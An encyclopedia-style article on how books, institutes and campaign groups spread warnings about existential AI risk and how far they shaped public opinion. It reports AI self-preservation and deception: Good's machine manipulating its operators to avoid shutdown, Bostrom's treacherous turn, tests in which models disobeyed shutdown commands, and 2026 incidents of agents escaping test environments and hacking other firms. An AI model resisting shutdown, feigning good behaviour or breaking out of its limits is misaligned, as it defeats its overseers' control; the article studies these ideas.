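# Popular books, research institutes and campaign groups on advanced AI risk, and their effect on public awareness

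## The warning, its early voices and the meaning of public awareness

Advanced AI risk, often called existential risk from AI, is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For most of its history, the idea circulated among a few mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction authors. Between about 2013 and 2017 it reached bookshops, universities, open letters and newspapers, and by 2026 politicians, Nobel laureates and AI companies were discussing it in public. Popular books, research institutes and campaign groups did much to spread the idea. Their effect on what ordinary people know and think is harder to establish, partly because "public awareness" can mean several things, and partly because groups with a stake in the answer gathered much of the evidence.

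### The argument and the doubts about it

The warning starts from the claim that AI systems may come to exceed the best human minds in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Writers call a system that does so by a wide margin a superintelligence. They argue that people dominate other animals because of what human brains can do, and that no physical law guarantees that people will keep that position.

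A system may also pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Jack Williamson wrote about this in his 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an institute devoted to the problem, describes the story in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject that he published under the user name lukeprog. Williamson's robots have a directive to serve people and guard them from harm, but it leaves out most of what people value. They follow it by interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who objects.

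Finally, the system may resist correction. A machine cannot reach its goal once somebody has switched it off, so preventing the switch-off helps with almost any goal, even if nobody programmed the machine to want to survive. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine might do this without violence. It could recommend the appointment of its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men with no worries about their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. If all three steps hold, people who specified the goals badly will not get a second chance to correct them.

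Sceptics dispute each link in the argument. On capability, they mainly doubt that machines could improve themselves in a runaway process. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker article, said that nobody fully understood what intelligence is or knew whether it has an upper limit, whether better software alone could raise it without slow learning from experience, or whether a program could rewrite itself without crippling breakdowns. It added that no programmer had yet written code that could substantially improve itself. The argument that such machines are far off has weakened since then. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, said in 2023 that he had cut his estimate of the time until general-purpose AI from between 20 and 50 years to 20 years or less. On goals, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon agreed decades ago that people must keep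 a computer's goals in tune with their own, but he was not convinced that this would be difficult.

The main sceptical reply today disputes the last step of the argument. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, argues that a superintelligent machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. Defenders of the warning answer that nobody has to program it in, because the drive follows from having any goal at all. Some evidence now supports them. The AI company Anthropic reported in June 2025 that models in some test scenarios disobeyed direct commands in order to avoid shutdown or replacement. There is still dispute over whether far more capable systems would do the same and whether people could stop them.

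### Who gave the warning before 2013

Good published most of the argument long before anyone campaigned on it. In 1959 he predicted that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His best-known passage is from 1965, and Gizmodo noted that discussions of the subject rarely omit it. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

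Yet the same paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good was arguing for the project, with a condition attached. By 1970 he wanted an association to consider the matter, and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. His readers were mostly specialists. The wider public met the idea in fiction, from Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* in 1921 to the 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which a computer from the Cold War arms race takes control of the planet.

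*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the subject to readers of the technology magazine Wired. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with robots. He was troubled most by a passage he then found in Kurzweil's forthcoming book. It describes people handing over one decision after another because machines decide better, until turning the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without anyone seizing power or any machine resisting. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called him criminally insane but still saw merit in the reasoning.

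Joy grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He argued that all three share the danger of self-replication, since one self-copying robot or organism can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could cause such a disaster with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that a nuclear weapon requires. This mechanism differs from Good's and calls for different safeguards.

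In the same year the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened, which came close to the association that Good had asked for. "Singularity" was the fashionable word for a moment when machine intelligence overtakes the human kind and technology changes at enormous speed. The institute's job was to study the science and ethics of self-improving AI, and its most visible product was a conference, the Singularity Summit, which it started in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. A Stanford University programme helped to announce the first one. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, passed the press release to a mailing list with a note that seats were apparently going fast. (Eliezer Yudkowsky was a founder of the institute.)

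Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people at that year's summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498, and reported that Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, which comes from the same institute under its later name, gives a similar figure for ordinary attendance. The page also lists the programmes, which ranged well beyond AI risk. In 2009 Yudkowsky spoke on cognitive biases and giant risks, and his colleague Anna Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion, while other talks covered longevity, quantum computing and venture capital. The summits reached a small public, but some of the people who took part were influential. The speakers in 2010 included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind.

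Mainstream researchers responded in 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's most prominent professional body. He had known Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and was struck that people outside the field were now reading the 1965 paper like a Bible. He convened a panel of leading researchers, which AAAI asked to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI's distant future. The panel met that February at Asilomar in California, a symbolic site because molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

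The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on long-term concerns suggested telling outsiders about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing the reasons why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not set out those reasons, and came closest when they remarked that AI researchers themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. They reported a shared sense that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some panellists wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood.

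The reassurance was not unanimous either. David McAllester, who headed that subgroup, told The New Yorker that claiming 99 per cent certainty of safety for fifty years felt like hubris to him. *The Singularity* (July 2009), a computer scientist's blog post, reports McAllester's prediction that computers will definitely outthink people eventually, possibly within a couple of decades.

Newspaper readers got nearly the opposite impression from the one the chairs wanted to give. The New York Times put the panel on its front page in July, weeks before the interim report came out, under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The article described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI. Further down, it reported that they generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. The blogger thought the article read a bit like bad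 science fiction.

Bart Selman, the Cornell professor who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled in the slides of a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as too alarmist in 2009. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

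### What counts as public awareness

Some of the 2009 panellists believed that public concern was growing, citing Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. A survey would have been better evidence, although its results would have depended heavily on the question asked.

Pollsters can measure public awareness of AI risk in at least three ways. Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI when asked what could cause human extinction. Prompted agreement is the share who agree with a given statement about AI risk. Salience is how high people rank AI risk among the issues they care about.

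An interviewer asks Ruth, a hypothetical bus driver, what might wipe out humanity. She names nuclear war and, after some thought, a new disease, so she adds nothing to the count for AI on the first measure. The interviewer then reads her a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ruth sincerely agrees. But when she ranks fifteen political issues by their importance to her, AI comes thirteenth, well below rents and the local hospital. A newspaper could truthfully report either that Ruth wants the world to act on the risk of extinction from AI or that she doesn't think about it unless someone else raises it.

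The gap comes from how the questions are asked. A prompted question supplies the idea, and respondents can agree with it without giving up any other priority. An open question requires them to recall an issue themselves, so it probably favours whatever has been in the news that month. Salience questions make respondents choose between issues, so they are the best of the three as a rough guide to what people might vote on. A book or a protest could raise one of these measures without changing the other two, and a figure from one measure followed by a later figure from another does not show a trend.

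### More voices: reinforcement, dilution and crowding out

Before 2013 few people outside fiction gave the warning. Many did later, and observers disagree about whether the larger number helped. Reinforcement means that a warning gains force when people hear it from several independent or trusted sources. The early history gives a reason to expect this effect. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom told The New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the topic, and that academics kept away for fear of seeming flaky. Each respectable speaker reduces that fear for the next one. Selman's account partly fits this. The panel distrusted warnings from outsiders in 2009, but he credits the later change of mind mostly to progress in the technology.

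Whether the early voices were independent of one another matters as much as how many there were. Thiel co-founded the Singularity Summit, gave money to the institute that ran it, and spoke at the event, so counting each role as a separate source would overstate the number of independent voices.

Dilution is the opposite, a loss of force, and it takes three forms.

- Softening: each speaker tones the message down. The New Yorker's writer found Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* analytical in tone and sensed in it a fear of being forthright about its own argument.
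- Divergence: speakers describe different dangers. Good worried about the motivation of machines, Joy about robots and microbes that copy themselves.
- Contradiction: speakers give advice that nobody could follow all at once. The novelist Samuel Butler, in an essay of 1863, wanted people to destroy every machine, while Good wanted them to build the most powerful one soon.

Softening, contradiction and divergence call for different remedies. Plainer speech would fix softening but not contradiction, which it might make more obvious. Divergence may not need fixing if people see several distinct dangers as several reasons for care, but they could also see them as a sign that the experts are guessing.

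A separate worry is crowding out, where attention to one kind of AI harm reduces attention to another. Horvitz and Selman already had this worry when they complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems. Their own panel wanted people to study matters including privacy, legal liability for the errors of autonomous systems, and malicious software that learns about its victims. They assumed that attention was scarce but did not measure it.

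### Research institutes and campaign groups

Two kinds of organisation spread the warning after 2013. A research institute mainly produces studies and analysis, even if its staff also speak to the public. A campaign group, or advocacy group, mainly tries to change public opinion or law. They differ in what they count as success. An institute can consider a year good if it produces a result that only forty specialists read, while a campaign group would consider that year a failure and might prefer a vote in parliament to such a result.

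Some organisations have been both research institutes and campaign groups. The Singularity Institute ran both a research programme and a popular conference until it passed the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said that money from the transfer would help to pay for technical research, that he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and that the institute would change its name to end the confusion between the two organisations. The Future of Life Institute is called an institute and has ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it has also organised public letters, including one in 2023 for a halt to the training of advanced AI and one in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. It makes more sense to judge each piece of work from such organisations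 than to label the organisations themselves. A poll on superintelligence from a group that is petitioning against it may be sound, but readers should check the exact wording of the question first.

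## Popular books and how they reached readers

Between October 2013 and July 2014, three publishers brought out books on advanced AI risk. Thomas Dunne Books, a trade publisher in New York, issued *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, a documentary film-maker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, issued *Smarter Than Us* by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford. Oxford University Press followed with *Superintelligence* by Armstrong's colleague Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book became by far the best known of the three even though it was the hardest to read, so its success must have come from something other than easy prose.

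Before a book can change anything, a publisher has to take it on and promote it, and reviewers have to notice it. A recommendation from somebody famous helps a great deal. Early sales can put the book on a bestseller list, which brings in more buyers. Hardly any of those buyers run a company or sit in a parliament, but one who does may matter more than all the others.

### The first three books

Barrat wrote for people who had never thought about the subject. He explained Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and its history, and interviewed researchers such as Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. He claimed that extinction was likely unless people prepared very carefully, and he wanted them to start at once.

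Barrat's book received some attention from journalists. HuffPost put it on its list of the definitive technology books of 2013, and the Washington Post columnist Matt Miller interviewed Barrat and then devoted a column to the subject. Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, welcomed the book on a Scientific American blog as a counterweight to Kurzweil's optimism, though he was not an independent reviewer, since Barrat had cited him in it. The psychologist Gary Marcus questioned Barrat's claim that any sufficiently complex machine with goals will try to preserve itself and gather resources, since the AI of 2013 did neither. But he granted that machines' goals might change as they became more intelligent, and thought Barrat was right to raise the matter.

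Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* is short enough to finish in an evening, and its publisher, MIRI, sold it as an e-book at whatever price the buyer chose. Armstrong focused on the problem that a computer does what its instructions literally require, and nobody yet knows how to write down human values precisely enough for a very powerful computer to follow them safely. In the last chapter, "That's Where You Come In", he asks readers to support research on this problem. MIRI was one of the few places doing that research, so the book was partly an appeal on its publisher's behalf.

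Bostrom said in his preface that he had written for an earlier version of himself, and warned that many of his points were probably wrong. His argument rests on two claims. The first, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily kinder. The second is that staying switched on and gaining resources help a machine achieve almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, has a use for every atom on Earth, including those in people.

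Bostrom then argued that testing is unreliable. A weak machine that understands its makers will shut it down if it misbehaves has a reason to behave well, whatever its real goal is. It can drop the pretence once it is strong enough. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, even years of good behaviour in the laboratory are weak evidence that a machine is safe. He asked for able people to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one. He did not ask ordinary readers to sign a petition.

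### How *Superintelligence* found its public

The first reviewers were respectful but a little doubtful. The Economist noted in August 2014 that Bostrom had to base much of the book on speculation, but still found it valuable because the prospect of a second intelligent species on Earth deserved hard thought, even if it was remote.

In August, Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The New York Times ranked the book seventeenth on its list of bestselling science books for that month. Musk's recommendation may have sold many copies, which would fit the timing, although the Economist's review could also have helped. The list covered only science books, which face much less competition than general non-fiction, and it gave no sales figures, so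 books labelled "bestsellers" can have sold very different numbers of copies.

In January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was concerned about superintelligence, that he agreed with Musk, and that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. In March he recommended Bostrom's book on stage at a conference in China where Musk was also speaking. The two famous readers may not have formed their views independently, since Gates mentioned Musk when he explained his own.

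Musk's message also reached many people who would never read academic philosophy. It compared AI with nuclear weapons but left out the hundreds of pages of conditions and doubts that Bostrom had attached to his conclusion, so in this case the message became harsher as it spread.

### Readers who founded laboratories

Some critics argue that the books helped create the danger they described. A reader who fears a superintelligent machine must first believe that someone can build one. An ambitious reader may then decide to build it first, believing that it will be the most important machine in history and that careless people are about to build it.

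The clearest evidence for the charge comes from Sam Altman. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. That December he, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI, at first a non-profit laboratory and later the maker of ChatGPT. Altman went further in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in building general-purpose AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was teasing one of his fiercest opponents, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, so the message is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. It is also not evidence that popular books had an influence, because in 2015 Yudkowsky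 was known for his online essays and the Singularity Summit and had not published a trade book on AI.

Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, has said in interviews that reading Kurzweil's popular book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2000 convinced him that computing power would keep growing exponentially. But Kurzweil was mostly hopeful about the result. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, a conversation with the journalist Chris Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore discusses how science fiction and comic books formed the early views of Silicon Valley's leaders.

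Court papers from Musk's later legal dispute with OpenAI point to other motives. In his 2024 complaint, Musk traced his fear of AI to a 2012 meeting with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, two years before Bostrom's book was published. Altman told Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, disclosed in the litigation, that he had concluded almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

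Altman's email also contains the usual reply to the charge, that the laboratories would have come anyway. For DeepMind, the reply is sound with respect to these books, because its founders started the company in 2010 and Google bought it in January 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out. Money was also already going into the field after neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012. The reply is weaker for OpenAI, because Altman was praising Bostrom while planning the laboratory, and its founders presented it to the public as a safer alternative to a race between companies. Altman also had an interest in believing that AI would be built anyway, since he wanted to build it, although he wrote this privately and years before any lawsuit.

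The books probably helped to give OpenAI its stated purpose. The founders' own words are not enough to establish whether, or by how much, the books sped up the technology.

### Four books from 2017 to 2020

Most of the next group of authors had established reputations. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. He opens with a story about a secret team whose AI takes over the world economy, then lays out a range of possible futures and asks readers which they would prefer. Barack Obama put the book on his list of favourites for 2018.

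Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), had co-written the textbook from which many AI researchers learned their subject. The 2009 panel had objected that earlier warnings came from outsiders, but readers could not easily dismiss Russell as one. He wanted engineers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them by watching what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so would be evidence that it was doing something they disliked.

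In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treated AI as one danger among many, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential within the next hundred years at one in ten, higher than for any other single cause. The figure was easy to repeat, though he presented it as his own judgement. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, also from 2020, begins with biased software already in use in courts and companies. Christian connects these failures to the more distant danger from advanced AI because in both cases a system pursues what its makers specified rather than what they wanted.

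Tegmark asked readers to decide what kind of future they wanted, and Russell asked engineers to change their methods, but none of the four asked governments to ban advanced AI.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, on 16 September 2025. They argue that companies train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose a system's goals precisely. They also argue that a superintelligence with its own goals would come into conflict with people and win. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, adds that the contest "wouldn't even be close". Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to halt research toward superintelligence, strict enough that nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips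 of 2024 without monitoring.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was part of MIRI's turn from technical research to public communication. In a summer newsletter before the book came out, MIRI called it the institute's major attempt to warn both the policy world and the general public. MIRI urged supporters to preorder the book and offered those who did two online events with the writers. It also invited graphic designers to compete to design the advertisements.

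Advance orders matter because bestseller lists compare weekly sales, and these orders generally count in the week of publication. A few thousand buyers can lift a book much higher if they all buy at once than if they spread their purchases over a year. Bulk orders generally don't count towards the rankings, so campaigners ask for individual ones. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and MIRI (2026) thanked its supporters, telling them that it might never have done so without their help. The listing reflects good organisation as well as public demand, in proportions that nobody has measured, and like the 2014 list it doesn't show how many copies were sold. In the same message, MIRI asked supporters to help a documentary film in the same way by buying tickets for its opening weekend.

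Reviewers agreed that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was blunt but disagreed about almost everything else. The book's entry in Kris Yotam's wiki records the extremes. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future has a duty to read it. The New Yorker included it among the best books of the year so far. The book was still drawing criticism months after publication. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Neil Chilson objected that the book made an extraordinary claim but offered a chain of thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence it needed.

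The most useful criticism came from a reviewer who accepted about half of the argument and had spent years disputing the other half with Yudkowsky in person. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, found that the book proves much less than its title states, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length for three premises but rely on two more that they leave unstated. The reviewer also argued that most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't believe anyone can or will build a superintelligence, not because they have concluded that one would be safe. If so, news of what AI systems can do may frighten the public more than any argument about their goals.

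Other reviewers asked whether the book's style suited its purpose. Each chapter begins with a parable, such as one about alien birds debating the right number of stones for a nest, or one about Aztec warriors who know nothing of guns. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's reviewer, in *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, thought that these sometimes read like gibberish and talked both down and up to the reader. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, connected its bluntness to an older disagreement about tone. People who want gradual reform think that a moderate tone keeps governments, universities and companies willing to listen, while MIRI thinks that the public is tired of cautious phrasing and will respond to a plain statement. Alexander observed that each side sincerely holds its position and also believes that its position makes better publicity.

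A reviewer for the magazine Arc noted that Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately want a safe superintelligence, perhaps built by descendants who have re-engineered themselves to be more intelligent. The reviewer believed that they play this down in the book to build a broad coalition behind a halt. A religious conservative and a trade unionist can both support a halt now, but might well disagree about what should happen afterwards.

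A broad range of people took an interest in the book. Jon Bateman interviewed Soares for a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, and remarked on the range of prominent people who thought him worth hearing. Two staff members of The American Conservative, a right-wing magazine, questioned him for its *TAC Right Now*. Mark Huntington, a doctor, reviewed the book for the journal Family Medicine under the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Huntington, 2026). The endorsements printed with the book also went beyond AI researchers and included one from Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, who called it the best simple explanation of the problem he had read.

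### An audience at Harvard

Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, tried to find out whether a public book talk on 11 March 2026 changed anyone's mind, which reviews and rankings don't show. They describe the result in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human goals better than older kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

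About 180 people attended the talk. Of these, 129 filled in an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 did so afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both responses for 89 people. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent.

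The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, while the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median is the answer of the middle person, here the 45th of 89, and Kestin and Soares recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range. If a few people near the middle move into the next range, the median jumps by 20 points even though most people's answers haven't changed. The average gives a better idea of how far the audience as a whole moved.

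Respondents who said they had heard the least about the argument before that day changed their views the most. The table groups respondents by how much they said they had heard, using figures calculated from the percentages that Kestin and Soares published.

| Heard of the argument before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
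| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing before, and must also have moved up for the totals to add up. No self-described expert moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend weak.

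Chance is a poor explanation for the overall shift. If each of the 35 people who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split of 29 to 6 would be very rare. Kestin and Soares calculate that the split is 3,734 times more probable if each mover had a 29-in-35 chance of going up. They took the 29 in 35 from the result itself, and no other fixed chance would have produced so large a ratio. The ratio is evidence against chance, but it doesn't show what moved people.

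The audience may have reacted to the arguments, to Soares's manner, to the mood of the room, or to answering the same question twice in an evening. Kestin and Soares had no control group, which would have helped to separate these causes. They could, for instance, have asked the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, or asked half of the audience to wait outside. They mention that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after a talk that argued for them. Anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it.

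The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Its median answer before Soares's talk was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, which asked a similar question without the words about unimpeded companies. Before the talk, 93 per cent of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked students about the same statement in 2024, roughly 40 per cent agreed, though only four of the 89 people in the matched sample were undergraduates.

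The finding about newcomers has two further weaknesses. Respondents rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have decided they had known little beforehand. Also, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who left unconvinced were less likely to answer the second, the matched sample makes the talk look more persuasive than it was.

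Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Nobody asked audience members whether they had read the book, or checked what they thought a month later. The survey is decent evidence that an hour with an effective speaker raises concern that evening among interested people who are new to the subject, but it shows very little about how the book affects people who read it.

### Readers in Congress

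MIRI had wanted the book to reach policymakers as well as the public. Congressman Brad Sherman of California held it up during a hearing, recommended it, and said its title summed up its message. He didn't need persuading, since he had worried about superintelligence for many years and had given a speech about it in 2007.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the left-wing Congressional Progressive Caucus, may be a more important case. On 3 September 2026 he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Later that month thezvi, a newsletter whose writer shares the book's concerns, reported that Casar had become convinced of existential risk "directly" from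 reading Yudkowsky and Soares. If the report is right, the book helped lead a legislator to sponsor a bill close to its central demand within a year.

The report is second-hand, and confirming it would require Casar's own account, preferably with a date. His public statements give other reasons. In February 2026, five months after the book came out, he attacked the Defense Department for pressing Anthropic to drop its safety requirements. *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*, from the Congressional Progressive Caucus, quotes him on warrantless spying and machines making life-and-death decisions. He was describing what a government might do with an AI system under its control, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that nobody can control.

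In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. Representative Greg Casar's office published a letter in which he and other members of Congress demanded hearings, saying that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. In September, the radio presenter Leila Fadel asked him why he considered superintelligent AI such a danger. He said that a machine smarter than people could "defy commands to be turned off" and develop weapons of mass destruction (*Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, WYSO, 2026). He didn't mention a book, and his concerns could have come from reading Yudkowsky and Soares or from following the news that summer.

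The two explanations can both be true. The newsletter suggested that the book had prepared Casar and others to react to the incidents. That is plausible, because someone who already has a theory of why machines might escape will read about an escape differently. The later resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that the companies were building systems they couldn't control, explains much of the wider alarm in Congress. The Hindustan Times, in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, linked a rush of proposals from both parties to that warning. The resignation cannot account for Casar's bill, which he and Sanders had announced the week before.

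Soares's experience supports the idea that events helped the book get attention. He told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Then, in September 2026, a meeting with one representative grew as others came in, about six in all, asking how much time was left and what they should do. His book, published a year earlier, had made him an obvious person to ask, but the questions came after the hacking and the resignation.

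### Newer books and different warnings

In 2023 Barrat added a preface to a new edition of *Our Final Invention*. He wrote that he was glad many researchers had joined in the warning, but frightened because companies had since released powerful language models to the public. The book had introduced readers to a possibility in 2013. By the time he returned to the subject with *The Intelligence Explosion* in 2025, millions of people were already using the products of the companies it criticised.

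Garrison Lovely, a journalist, made a more political case in *Obsolete* (2026), which OR Books published with the left-wing magazine The Nation. The book is about an industry that aims to make human labour unnecessary, and it covers lost jobs and concentrated power as well as extinction. He wrote partly for sceptics and people on the left, and he faults AI safety researchers for focusing on technical solutions. He had first looked for moderate proposals that would not make him seem naive, then decided that this showed a lack of courage and that the industry's project had to stop. He offers the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s as a model for a public campaign, and credits it with changing President Reagan's position on arms control.

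Lovely reported in his newsletter, also called Obsolete, that retailers had run out of paperbacks and that the e-book was the top new release in Amazon's technology category. One can't tell whether selling out was impressive without knowing how many copies the shops had ordered, and the Amazon ranking covers only recent titles in one category. He is giving his royalties to Irreplaceable, a campaign group on whose board he sits, and he used the announcement to advertise its national walkout against AI on 20 October. Armstrong's short book had asked readers to support research, while Lovely encouraged his to join a demonstration.

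*The God Test*, by the writer Robert Wright, came out the same year. It treats AI as a turning point in the history of life and calls for new international government and an expansion of people's moral outlook, as Wright discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). The technology journalist Kevin Roose also published a book that year, about the race to superintelligence, and told CBS News that people now faced "very intelligent, charming sociopaths" (*Kevin Roose on AI*, 2026).

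By autumn, opponents of these books were recommending alternatives. In September, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, and Decca Muldowney published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a list for anxious friends and relatives. They see people who promise a wonderful machine and people who fear a murderous one as fundamentally alike, because both believe that an autonomous and powerful AI is bound to arrive. In November, the philosopher Shannon Vallor offered another list in Nautilus, *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026). She asked readers whether they were tired of doomsaying, a term she applied to both company chiefs who warn that AI may kill everyone and critics who warn that it will wreck the climate.

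## Research institutes and the money behind them

Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord wrote their books while working at the same small institute in Oxford. Tegmark was president of another, in Boston, and Yudkowsky and Soares worked at MIRI in California. The three institutes relied on a few large donations. Until about 2023 their staff worked mostly on research and on persuading scientists, donors and officials, and much less on persuading the general public.

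### Founders, hosts and first funders

The table lists eight bodies that opened between 2000 and 2017.

| Institute | Founders | Host | First funders | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | None | The Atkinses | At first to speed up smarter-than-human AI, later to make it safe |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), 2005 | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | James Martin | Humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to them |
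| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | University of Cambridge | Jaan Tallinn | Threats to human survival from technology |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | None | Elon Musk (first large gift) | Dangers to humanity, especially from AI |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2016 | Huw Price and colleagues | University of Cambridge, with partners | Leverhulme Trust | Opportunities and problems of AI, near and distant |
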